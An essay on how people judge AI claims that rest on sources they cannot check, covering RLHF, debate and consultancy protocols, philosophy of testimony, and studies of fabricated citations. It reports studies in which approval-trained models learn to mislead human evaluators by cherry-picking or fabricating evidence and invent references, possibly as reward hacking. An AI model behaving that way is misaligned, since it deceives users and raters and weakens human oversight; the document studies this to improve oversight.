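# How people judge AI claims that rest on sources they cannot check

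## What a person judging an AI's claim has to take on trust

Testimony is any report, spoken or written, that someone believes because another party said it. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does an encyclopedia editor who prints the date of a battle. Hardly anyone who believes such reports has checked them, and philosophers disagree about what makes the belief reasonable. AI systems now produce testimony too when they answer questions, write reports and cite sources, and someone has to accept or reject their claims. Researchers who study AI supervision call this person the judge. The judge often knows less than the AI, and many of the AI's claims depend on events that neither observed, such as a drug trial at a hospital years ago.

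### Why people judge what an AI produces

Some of this judging happens while developers train a system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the technique well established but warns that human feedback can be "inconsistent, systematically flawed, or incomplete". A rater's mistake matters more here than in a single conversation, because a model rewarded for a convincing error learns to produce more such errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement".

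People also judge AI output when they decide whether to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A doctor who reads an AI's summary of the medical literature must also choose whether to check it or trust it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that much research on oversight aims at better training signals, whereas the user of a finished system usually has one model's answer and must accept or reject it.

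### When the AI knows more than the judge

Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give this example in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. The physicist has a reason to give lazy or incorrect answers, so long as they look good. An AI with superhuman knowledge of physics is in the same position when people rate its answers.

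In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate output that small language models produced before and after a standard RLHF procedure. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. After the training, people approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely improved. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking or fabricating evidence.

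Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and a judge with more time would presumably do better. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and, on one of its benchmarks, also made four kinds of misleading language more frequent, including unverified claims.

Giving the judge an AI helper does not obviously solve this. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions related to AI safety. In one condition, an AI model offered each person up to three candidate answers with short rationales. Three-person committees were about as accurate with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). But on the questions that the same model got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy was 20.6% with the help and 36.7% without it. Shi and colleagues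 caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the help. Still, people often seem to have followed the AI when it was wrong, which is when an independent judge is useful.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people supervising them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an idea that many of these methods share, which is to break a task that people cannot judge into smaller tasks that they can, then use those verdicts to judge the whole. The methods are still mostly at the research stage, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

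### Consultancy and debate

Consultancy is the simplest arrangement, and researchers use it mainly as a baseline. The judge has to choose between two answers to a question. A single AI defends an assigned answer, which in the experiments is wrong half of the time. The AI makes its case and replies to the judge's questions, and then the judge picks an answer. The AI succeeds only if the judge picks the one it defended. Since nobody else can point out what the AI has left out, the judge has to think of every awkward question alone. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept an ordinary chatbot's answer is in much the same position, although a chatbot normally picks its own answer.

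Debate adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, laid out the game in five steps:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each plays to win.

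The last step is meant to reward honesty, because a debater that lies gives its opponent a way to win. That works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an open empirical question for any particular setting. Experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) have tested debate with human judges.

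"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when a debater sees nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the considerations for and against every destination. The debaters follow a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it halfway, for example by proposing Hawaii, has conceded the point and loses.

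A short debate can settle a very large question, such as how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. Suppose Alice states a total. The judge cannot check every number in the range, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false as well, and Bob picks a false one. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and declares a winner.

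Barnes and colleagues give a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and an honest one says there are eight. They then dispute the number of primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five and the honest one four. Finally, they dispute the number between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater claims two and the honest one claims one. Anyone can see that only 7 is prime there. The honest debater had made the opponent define "between" in advance, because otherwise the opponent could have counted 5 in both intervals.

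The claim at the bottom of such a chain is called a leaf claim. Nobody breaks it down further, and the judge must accept or reject it as it stands. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the same procedure in general terms in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The debaters focus on one branch of the argument, and the human judge rules only on the final sub-problem.

A critic of debate posed a hard case in which a time traveller tells a judge from the year 1800, "Today I played Fortnite" (a video game), and an opponent denies it. The critic thought the traveller would first have to convince the judge that electricity, computers and the internet exist. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the complete justification might indeed be a tree of 2^1000 statements, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but that a debate follows only one path through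 the tree. That path might end at the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair will repel each other slightly, which the judge could test if given two balloons.

The judge learns that a capable opponent, free to attack any part of the traveller's story, chose this part and was wrong about it. The judge still does not understand computers, and accepts the parts the opponent did not attack without checking them. Barnes and colleagues make this a rule of their game, in which the judge may treat a claim as true if both debaters agree on it.

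### Leaf claims that rest on testimony

The debate could easily have ended on a claim that is harder to check than the one about balloons. Suppose the opponent grants that video games are possible but says that the traveller spent today in a library. No experiment available in 1800 could test that. The two disagree about what one person did on one day, and the judge has only their word and whatever records they produce.

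A judge can settle some leaf claims on the spot, such as a piece of arithmetic or a visible contradiction between two statements by the same debater. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who reviews an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has the records of speakers and rooms, picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the AI says in its defence.

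A person judging an AI's claim can work out in a moment that 14 patients out of 200 make 7%, but has to trust other people's reports that 14 patients fell ill. That number depends on what nurses recorded, what investigators counted and what a journal printed. Looking it up somewhere else helps, but it swaps one report for another. In principle someone could repeat the trial, so what a judge can check depends partly on their time and money. Most people still have to rely on testimony for most facts in medicine or history, such as a trial result or an ancient date.

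In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that debaters may show a judge small pieces of something too large to examine in full, such as a long document or a huge image, but only if the debaters cannot lie about the pieces themselves. They remarked that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their first experiment met this condition because the debaters could reveal only real pixels from a real image. When an AI cites an article, the judge has no such assurance. The judge sees the AI's description of the article, which may be wrong, and the article is itself somebody's account of what happened.

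Early work on debate mostly avoided claims of this kind. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that their debaters could answer from understanding, and they ran into trouble with one about the odd behaviour of slinkies (coiled spring toys). Videos showed definitively what a slinky does, but the debaters could not easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team decided that it did not need debate to work where a debater could offer only empirical evidence and no explanation. That was a sensible way to make progress on reasoning, but it set aside a large share of what people ask AI systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether lying stays harder than telling the truth once a debate leaves "easily fact-checkable statements". Buhl and colleagues list reliable human judgement among the assumptions of their argument for debate.

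In a talk dated December 9, 2023, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said that AI debaters should back up any contingent factual claim, meaning one that reasoning alone cannot establish. He gave as examples links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run. Running the code settles the matter immediately. A link moves the judge's trust from the AI to the paper's authors, but only if the paper is real and contains what the AI attributes to it. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, Bowman answered that the method relies on the human to check everything, including that the evidence comes from its stated source.

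### Additive Q

In an invented example, an AI system writes in a report that a food additive, additive Q, raises the risk of kidney stones. It cites a journal article, an encyclopedia entry and a statement by a medical society. These are appeals to authority, since each supports the claim by pointing to someone who asserts it. Before reading the report, the person judging the claim gave it a probability of 0.2, which means that among a hundred claims that seemed equally likely, they would expect about twenty to be true.

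The judge cannot feed additive Q to volunteers and wait for kidney stones. Whether the three citations should move the judge far from 0.2, or at all, depends on questions about the sources and about the judge:

1. When is it reasonable to believe a source that one cannot check, and does it matter that an AI chose the source?
2. Do the article, the entry and the statement exist? Language models sometimes produce fabricated citations, which are references to works that nobody wrote.
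3. Does each one contain the finding for which the AI cites it? The article may be real and concern a different additive, which would make this a misattributed citation.
4. Are there really three sources? If the encyclopedia's editors and the medical society both relied on the article, the judge has one source and two echoes of it.
5. How much authority do an encyclopedia and a medical society deserve on this particular question?
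6. How much of the verdict comes from the judge's starting figure of 0.2, or from a habit of trusting any text that has references?
7. Would a second AI, rewarded for defeating the first, expose a fault in the citations to a judge who has never seen the article?

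## When it is reasonable to believe a source one cannot check

Most philosophers agree that people can learn from what others tell them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, describes the remaining dispute as one about how and when. Some hold that a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence ultimately comes from the hearer's own perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to those other sources. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony gives a reason for belief in its own right, much as eyesight does. A reductionist who reads that additive Q raises the risk of kidney stones wants evidence about the source before believing it, while an anti-reductionist may believe it unless something seems wrong.

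### Hume: trust as a lesson of experience

David Hume gave the classic reductionist account of testimony in section 10, on miracles, of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony, but he saw no necessary connection between a person's saying something and its being true. He argued that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and that we should trust them only as far as that experience goes. He says a hearer should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. The unlikeliness of the event also counts against the report.

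C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), asked whose experience Hume meant. If it is the experience of humankind, each of us knows about it almost entirely through testimony, and the argument is circular. If it is the hearer's own experience, there is far too little of it. Most people have never watched a birth, traced the circulation of the blood or surveyed a coastline, yet they accept what others report about these things. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Coady may dismiss experience too early. A small child who hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano can see that they are looking at it, and so gets evidence that speakers usually know what they are talking about. Goldman does not press the point, and this kind of evidence seems a weak basis for believing a report of a drug trial.

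On Hume's account, a person judging an AI's claim should look at the AI's record. But the person has seen that record only on claims that someone could check. If a developer trained the AI on people's approval, it will probably be more accurate on those claims than on claims no one could check. A person who follows Hume's method and judges the uncheckable claims by the AI's record on the checkable ones would then probably trust them too much.

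### Reid and Coady: a default right to believe

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought nature gave people two matching dispositions. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he called them the principle of veracity, a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to express what one really thinks, and the principle of credulity, a tendency to believe what others say. His main evidence was that small children believe nearly everything and learn from experience to hold back. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in infancy and grow with age.

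Coady also argued that the existence of a shared language shows that a good deal of testimony is true, because an outsider could never work out what a community's words meant if its statements bore no relation to the facts. In 1993 Tyler Burge, another anti-reductionist, stated the rule that a person may accept what is presented as true and is intelligible to them "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

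The usual objection to a default right to believe what people say is that it licenses gullibility. Coady's argument shows at most that people are right about many things, which could be mostly everyday matters such as the weather. It gives no assurance that a salesman is describing a car accurately. Goldman adds that a default right doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both.

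When the speaker is an AI, only one of Reid's two principles clearly holds. Readers are still inclined to believe what they read, because the text looks like a person's, but the AI has no natural tendency to speak the truth. Some of that human habit may survive in the text used to train it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the artifacts of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something and where. If that is right, an AI should reproduce the style of a medical article more reliably than the facts about who found what, which make up a citation.

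A hearer also loses the default right to believe a speaker when they learn something that undermines it. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener is entitled to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning that a developer trained an AI to win approval is a weaker reason for doubt, since such an AI may still be right most of the time. But it seems enough to end the judge's right to believe the AI without looking further, at least on questions where raters could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

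### Fricker and Lackey: the speaker or the statement

Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) argues that a hearer need not show that testimony in general is reliable, which Coady had made to look hopeless, but must assess the particular speaker on the particular occasion, watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Much of this monitoring is automatic, as when we notice that someone is being evasive. Fricker argues that a report is likely to be true if the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject, but that people are insincere or incompetent often enough to make unmonitored trust foolish.

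Critics reply that hearers often have no signs of trustworthiness to monitor. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows nothing about the stranger, yet seems entitled to follow them. Either Fricker's requirement is so weak that a glance at the stranger's face meets it, or it makes a great many ordinary beliefs unreasonable.

A chatbot has no face to read, and a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. It is not clear what sincerity would mean for a chatbot. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, focuses on the output rather than the process behind it, and concludes that some but not all of what language models produce is "bullshit", the philosophers' term for talk that is careless of the truth.

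Jennifer Lackey had already argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that whether people can learn from a statement depends on the statement's reliability rather than the speaker's beliefs. One part of that reliability is whether the speaker would have made the statement even if it were false. In one of her cases, a schoolteacher believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately out of duty, and the pupils come to know things that the teacher does not believe. In the opposite case, Jill sincerely and correctly tells Phil that she saw an orca from her boat. She is about to open a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she had not seen one, so Phil does not know there was one.

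Defenders of the older view can answer that the pupils' knowledge comes from biologists, who do believe in evolution, and that the teacher only passes it along. In practice, a hearer also usually cannot tell whether a statement is reliable. Lackey herself requires the hearer to have positive reasons for accepting it, which raises much of Hume's question again.

Still, her account fits an AI most easily, because the judge can apply the test without settling whether the AI has beliefs. The blogger Rodney suggests that AI output may resemble Jill's report, since the model would have produced a confident answer whatever the truth was. How far that holds depends on the set-up. Suppose an AI finds an article on additive Q and summarises it. If the trial had found no effect, the summary would probably have been different. In consultancy, by contrast, the AI argues that additive Q is harmful whenever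 the experimenters tell it to. Its endorsement is then no evidence for the answer, and only the particular evidence it brings can persuade a careful judge.

### Hardwig: good reasons without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose person A has done the research and has good reasons to believe a claim. Person B has not done the research and may be unable to follow A's reasons, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Then B has good reasons to believe the claim.

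B's reasons are unusual because finding out about A's research does not strengthen the case for the claim. It gives B evidence only that A knows what A is talking about. A chain of such appeals can be longer, with B relying on C, who vouches for A, but it has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself.

Hardwig finds the same dependence among scientists. He describes a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. He remarks that most footnotes citing other work are appeals to authority. If all beliefs that rest on such authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

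Hardwig concludes that a lay person who recognises someone as an expert ought to defer rather than make up their own mind. The lay person can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether they are any good. He allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to lay people than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

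The weak point is the first step, recognising the expert. Hardwig admits that lay people will catch only the more obvious quacks, and that even careful ones will sometimes trust a phony. When the best experts disagree, he says, lay people must suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis.

In Hardwig's terms, an AI that reports on additive Q can only be a middle link in the chain, because it has not run a trial. The person judging its claim needs good reasons to think that the AI has good reasons to think that some investigators had good reasons. If the citation is fabricated, the chain looks complete but has no investigators at the end. Hardwig's exceptions apply to the middle link too, so an AI that gains by being believed is in the position of an interested witness, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

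### Goldman: the novice and two experts

Hardwig described a lay person's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman objects that a lay person who cannot share the experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinion on the subject, or none they trust, and cannot become an expert in time. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

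Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric: a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, so the expert's arguments seldom directly justify the novice in believing it. They may do so indirectly if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a rebuttal, because the novice can then infer that the first probably knows more. Debate between AI systems relies partly on the same inference. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it.

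Agreement from other experts adds nothing to a source's own word if they would repeat it whether it was true or false, as a guru's followers might. A smaller group of experts may deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument.

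Goldman treats degrees, accreditation and the assessments of other experts as another form of agreement among experts, because certifiers pass people who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers themselves accept. Credentials can therefore mislead when a whole profession is mistaken. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which has many credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise.

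If only one of two experts has a reason to lie or shade the truth, a novice may reasonably trust the other more. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can often find out who paid for a study, but they will have much more trouble spotting a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating findings to attract funds.

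Goldman thinks an expert's past track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices who cannot judge an expert's current claims can still judge some earlier ones, because a claim they cannot check at one time may be one they can check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. The same goes for a mechanic's prediction that a certain repair will fix the car. A novice who repeatedly sees someone get such things right, where a lucky guess is unlikely, can conclude that the person has real expertise, and can extend some of that trust to people whom the expert trained or recommends. But often a novice cannot check the record, as when a juror has to weigh two expert witnesses during a trial.

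Goldman's conclusion is mixed, a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Using his tests well also takes some knowledge, for example to tell a relevant qualification from an impressive but irrelevant one.

### Whether an AI's output is testimony at all

An AI's answers are testimony in the broad sense of the word. Philosophers who deny that AI can testify use a narrower sense, in which testifying requires more than producing true sentences.

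Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot assert anything, because to assert something is to take responsibility for it, and machines cannot bear responsibility. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a speaker who makes a claim undertakes to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. They compare an AI's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A person may notice that the parrot is reliable and draw conclusions from its squawks, but that person then answers for the conclusions. In their view, an AI's statement gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it. They admit that this leaves a gap, because the person who vouches may have no way to verify what the machine says.

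The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes the related complaint that text from a language model has no author who stakes a reputation on it or keeps thinking about the question afterwards. When people assert things, others keep track of who was right, question them, and trace a claim back through the people who repeated it. The point about reputation seems overstated, since users compare the reliability of different models and a developer can lose business over a bad one. But a developer's general reputation is very different from an author's commitment to one sentence about additive Q.

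On the other side, Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that the standard theories of testimony were built around people. They assume that a testifier has intentions, is open to praise and blame for what they say, and can be trusted in the full sense, which includes being able to betray that trust. Freiman accepts that an AI meets none of these conditions and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. It covers output that expresses a claim, that an AI generated without a human directly involved, and that the hearer experiences much as they would a person's testimony. A recorded station announcement does not count, nor does a phone reading out a text message from one's brother. Freiman holds the many people and institutions behind the system responsible for its output, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among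 them.

Freiman and Boaz Miller put forward a bolder defence earlier. They argue that if an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement is an assertion, the same announcement made by a computer is one too, because passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that they do not learn in the same way. In the standard case, a speaker cooperates with the hearer and cares about getting things right for them. Almotahari regards this as a form of respect, which calls for respect in return within a joint activity. Nobody owes a present-day language model such respect, so it cannot be cooperating and therefore cannot assert. This argument will persuade only those who think the speaker's attitude matters in passing on knowledge. Someone who thinks a reliable link between words and facts is enough can accept that the model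 respects no one and still call its output testimony. Almotahari allows that language models might convey knowledge as reliable clocks do.

Others look for something in between. *Chatting with Bots* starts from the way that assertion develops and proposes a category of "proto-assertion".

The two sides are closer on practice than on theory. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", yet she grants that a traveller who discovers the automation still has good grounds for believing the train times. The dispute does affect the judge's starting point, however. If an AI's output is not testimony, the default right to believe testimony that Reid and Burge defend does not cover it, and the judge should treat the AI like an instrument whose accuracy someone has to measure. This raises a concern about AI systems trained on approval, because their training favours answers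 people like, which may not be accurate.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) tries to define what reliance on an AI system requires without attributing beliefs to the system. The system must be competent and respond to the situation of the people who depend on it. It should also give them a detectable sign of when to rely on it, since a source that is right on average can still fail to detect when it is unreliable in a particular case.

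### What is left when fluency costs nothing

A well-organised, confident answer with references used to be some evidence of knowledge, because few people could write one without knowing the subject. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a writer produces such an answer for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 3. A judge who initially gave the claim about additive Q a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, should raise the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. If an AI produces an equally impressive answer for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and the judge should move only from 0.2 to about 0.21.

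These figures are invented, but Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that approval training pushes in this direction. If so, several of the older grounds for trust weaken together. A listener who monitors a speaker for trustworthiness, as Fricker recommends, has few honest signals to go on. Smooth replies, which Goldman already distrusted, are even weaker evidence. Agreement among several AI systems is doubtful support if their developers trained them on similar text and ratings.

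A track record is better evidence, provided that its answers were shown to be right or wrong independently of the raters, as happens with forecasts and code that must run. The record also has to cover the same kind of claim, because a system that repairs software well may still misreport medical articles. And it should come from conditions like the judge's own, because a system might do well in tests where the graders know the answers and worse when the person asking does not.

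For most claims like the one about additive Q, the judge will have no such record, but can examine the people the AI cites. These people have employers, funders and colleagues, and they can lose their reputations, so Hardwig's exceptions and most of Goldman's tests apply to them as usual. If the cited article is real, the judge can ask who ran the trial and who paid for it.

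## Checking that a cited source exists

The easiest question for the judge to settle is whether the AI's three sources on additive Q exist. The judge can answer it with a search, without knowing anything about kidneys. This check also has to come early, because if a citation is fabricated, there are no investigators or funders to examine.

### How a model comes to invent a reference

A language model writes by predicting what text comes next. If someone asks it for a reference and it has no search tool, it predicts text in the usual form of a reference, with names, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers, instead of looking one up. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fill in this form with authors, title phrases and journals that often occur together in a research field. If the training text repeated a famous paper's reference many times, the most likely continuation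 is that reference. On an obscure topic, the parts still look right together, but there may be no paper that has all of them.

Repeating the same request gives this account some support. Xu and colleagues scored how often the same titles came back, with 0 meaning that none did. For DeepSeek's model, real references scored 0.58 and fabricated ones 0.23. The real titles that recurred most belonged to well-known papers.

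Models also don't seem to be copying fabricated references that are already in print. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published medical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was fabricated. The models rarely reproduced it, and the references they fabricated were generally new.

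Other references combine details from different real records. One model gave the exact title of a published heart study with the index number of an orthodontics paper. Among references that led to a real paper, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the rest. Recognising the first author is therefore weak evidence that the reference is accurate.

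A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with RLHF, and this may make it fabricate citations more often. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared freely downloadable models before and after that further training on 900 questions in law, science and medicine, and found that the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the further-trained models but lowered it in three of the four base models. Naboulsi also built a model as a crude stand-in for a hurried evaluator, giving it surface features of the citations but no information about whether they existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

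All of this fits the idea that developers reward answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. The trained models may just be better at following instructions when someone asks for citations. Testing whether the reward causes the fabrication would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do, so a causal link is possible but unproven.

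### Measured rates, and how much search helps

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that were fabricated ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade apologies, so a model could not stop when it ran out of real ones. Fabrication rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

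Topaz and colleagues ran a later test, with models released up to May 2026, and counted refusals separately. Overall, 55.4% of responses were fabrications, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined often. Of the references Opus 4.8 did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. People judging its citations are still better off than with a model that always answers, because a refusal misleads nobody.

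These models were working from memory, whereas a model with a search tool can copy a reference from a page it has found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten search-enabled systems, mostly from 2025, cited in their answers. If a link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, they concluded that the page had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those pages may have been real. The table compares some of the rates they found with some that Topaz and colleagues measured.

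| System | Set-up | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | from memory | 10.2% of responses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | from memory | 13.0% of responses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | from memory | 33.6% of responses |
| Ministral 3B | from memory | 98.4% of responses |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | with search | 3.0% of web addresses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | with search | 4.8% of web addresses |
| GPT-4.1 | with search | 5.4% of web addresses |
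| GPT-4o search preview | with search | 8.8% of web addresses |
| OpenAI deep research | many searches, long report | 3.5% of web addresses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | many searches, long report | 13.3% of web addresses |

The effect of search looks large, but the gap is not an exact measure of it, because the models differ and a web address is not the same as a journal reference. Search only helps when the model copies what it found. For four of the OpenAI systems, every dead link had probably never existed, which suggests that they wrote some addresses from memory even with a search tool available.

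Xu and colleagues found no benefit from switching search on, with an average rate of 52.7% without it and 54.8% with it. But this is weak evidence against search, because they used a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own tools. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a wholly invented citation, although it consistently got authors and identifiers wrong. They expect wholly invented citations to disappear as models improve.

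Wrong details in a citation are likely to go uncorrected for longer than an invented source. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. Only 50.9% of the references were right in every field, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Sometimes the authors, title and journal were all wrong, as if the model had swapped in another paper. When the models revised their entries against publishers' records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

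Checking links automatically also works well. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small tool for testing links, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the addresses that two of the models cited, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A working link shows only that a page exists at that address, and that page may not be the article the AI named.

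### An audit of 111 million references

Researchers use these models to write papers, and some fabricated references end up in those papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many, using about 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of the archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published medical and biological articles, of which the team took a random tenth.

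The matching went as follows:

1. Software extracted the references from each paper and picked out the title of each cited work.
2. It looked for a closely similar title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. A small language model went through the rest and removed entries that were probably not academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
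4. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
5. They looked up what remained in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match, or if several other papers cited the same title.

Many of the references that failed all five steps were real. Some were in publications that no catalogue covers, and in others the software had garbled the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any single reference fabricated. The unmatched share had been roughly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they took that share as the ordinary error rate and estimated fabrication as the excess over it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% in some later month. In a million references from that month, about 4,000 would be fabricated, but nobody could tell which of the 14,000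 unmatched references they were.

| Archive | Main subjects | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The audit's best-known number is 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. It is partly a projection, since the data end in August and the team assumed the trend continued to December. The projection looks reasonable because the four archives together had 12,738 fabricated citations in August, which would come to about 153,000 over twelve months.

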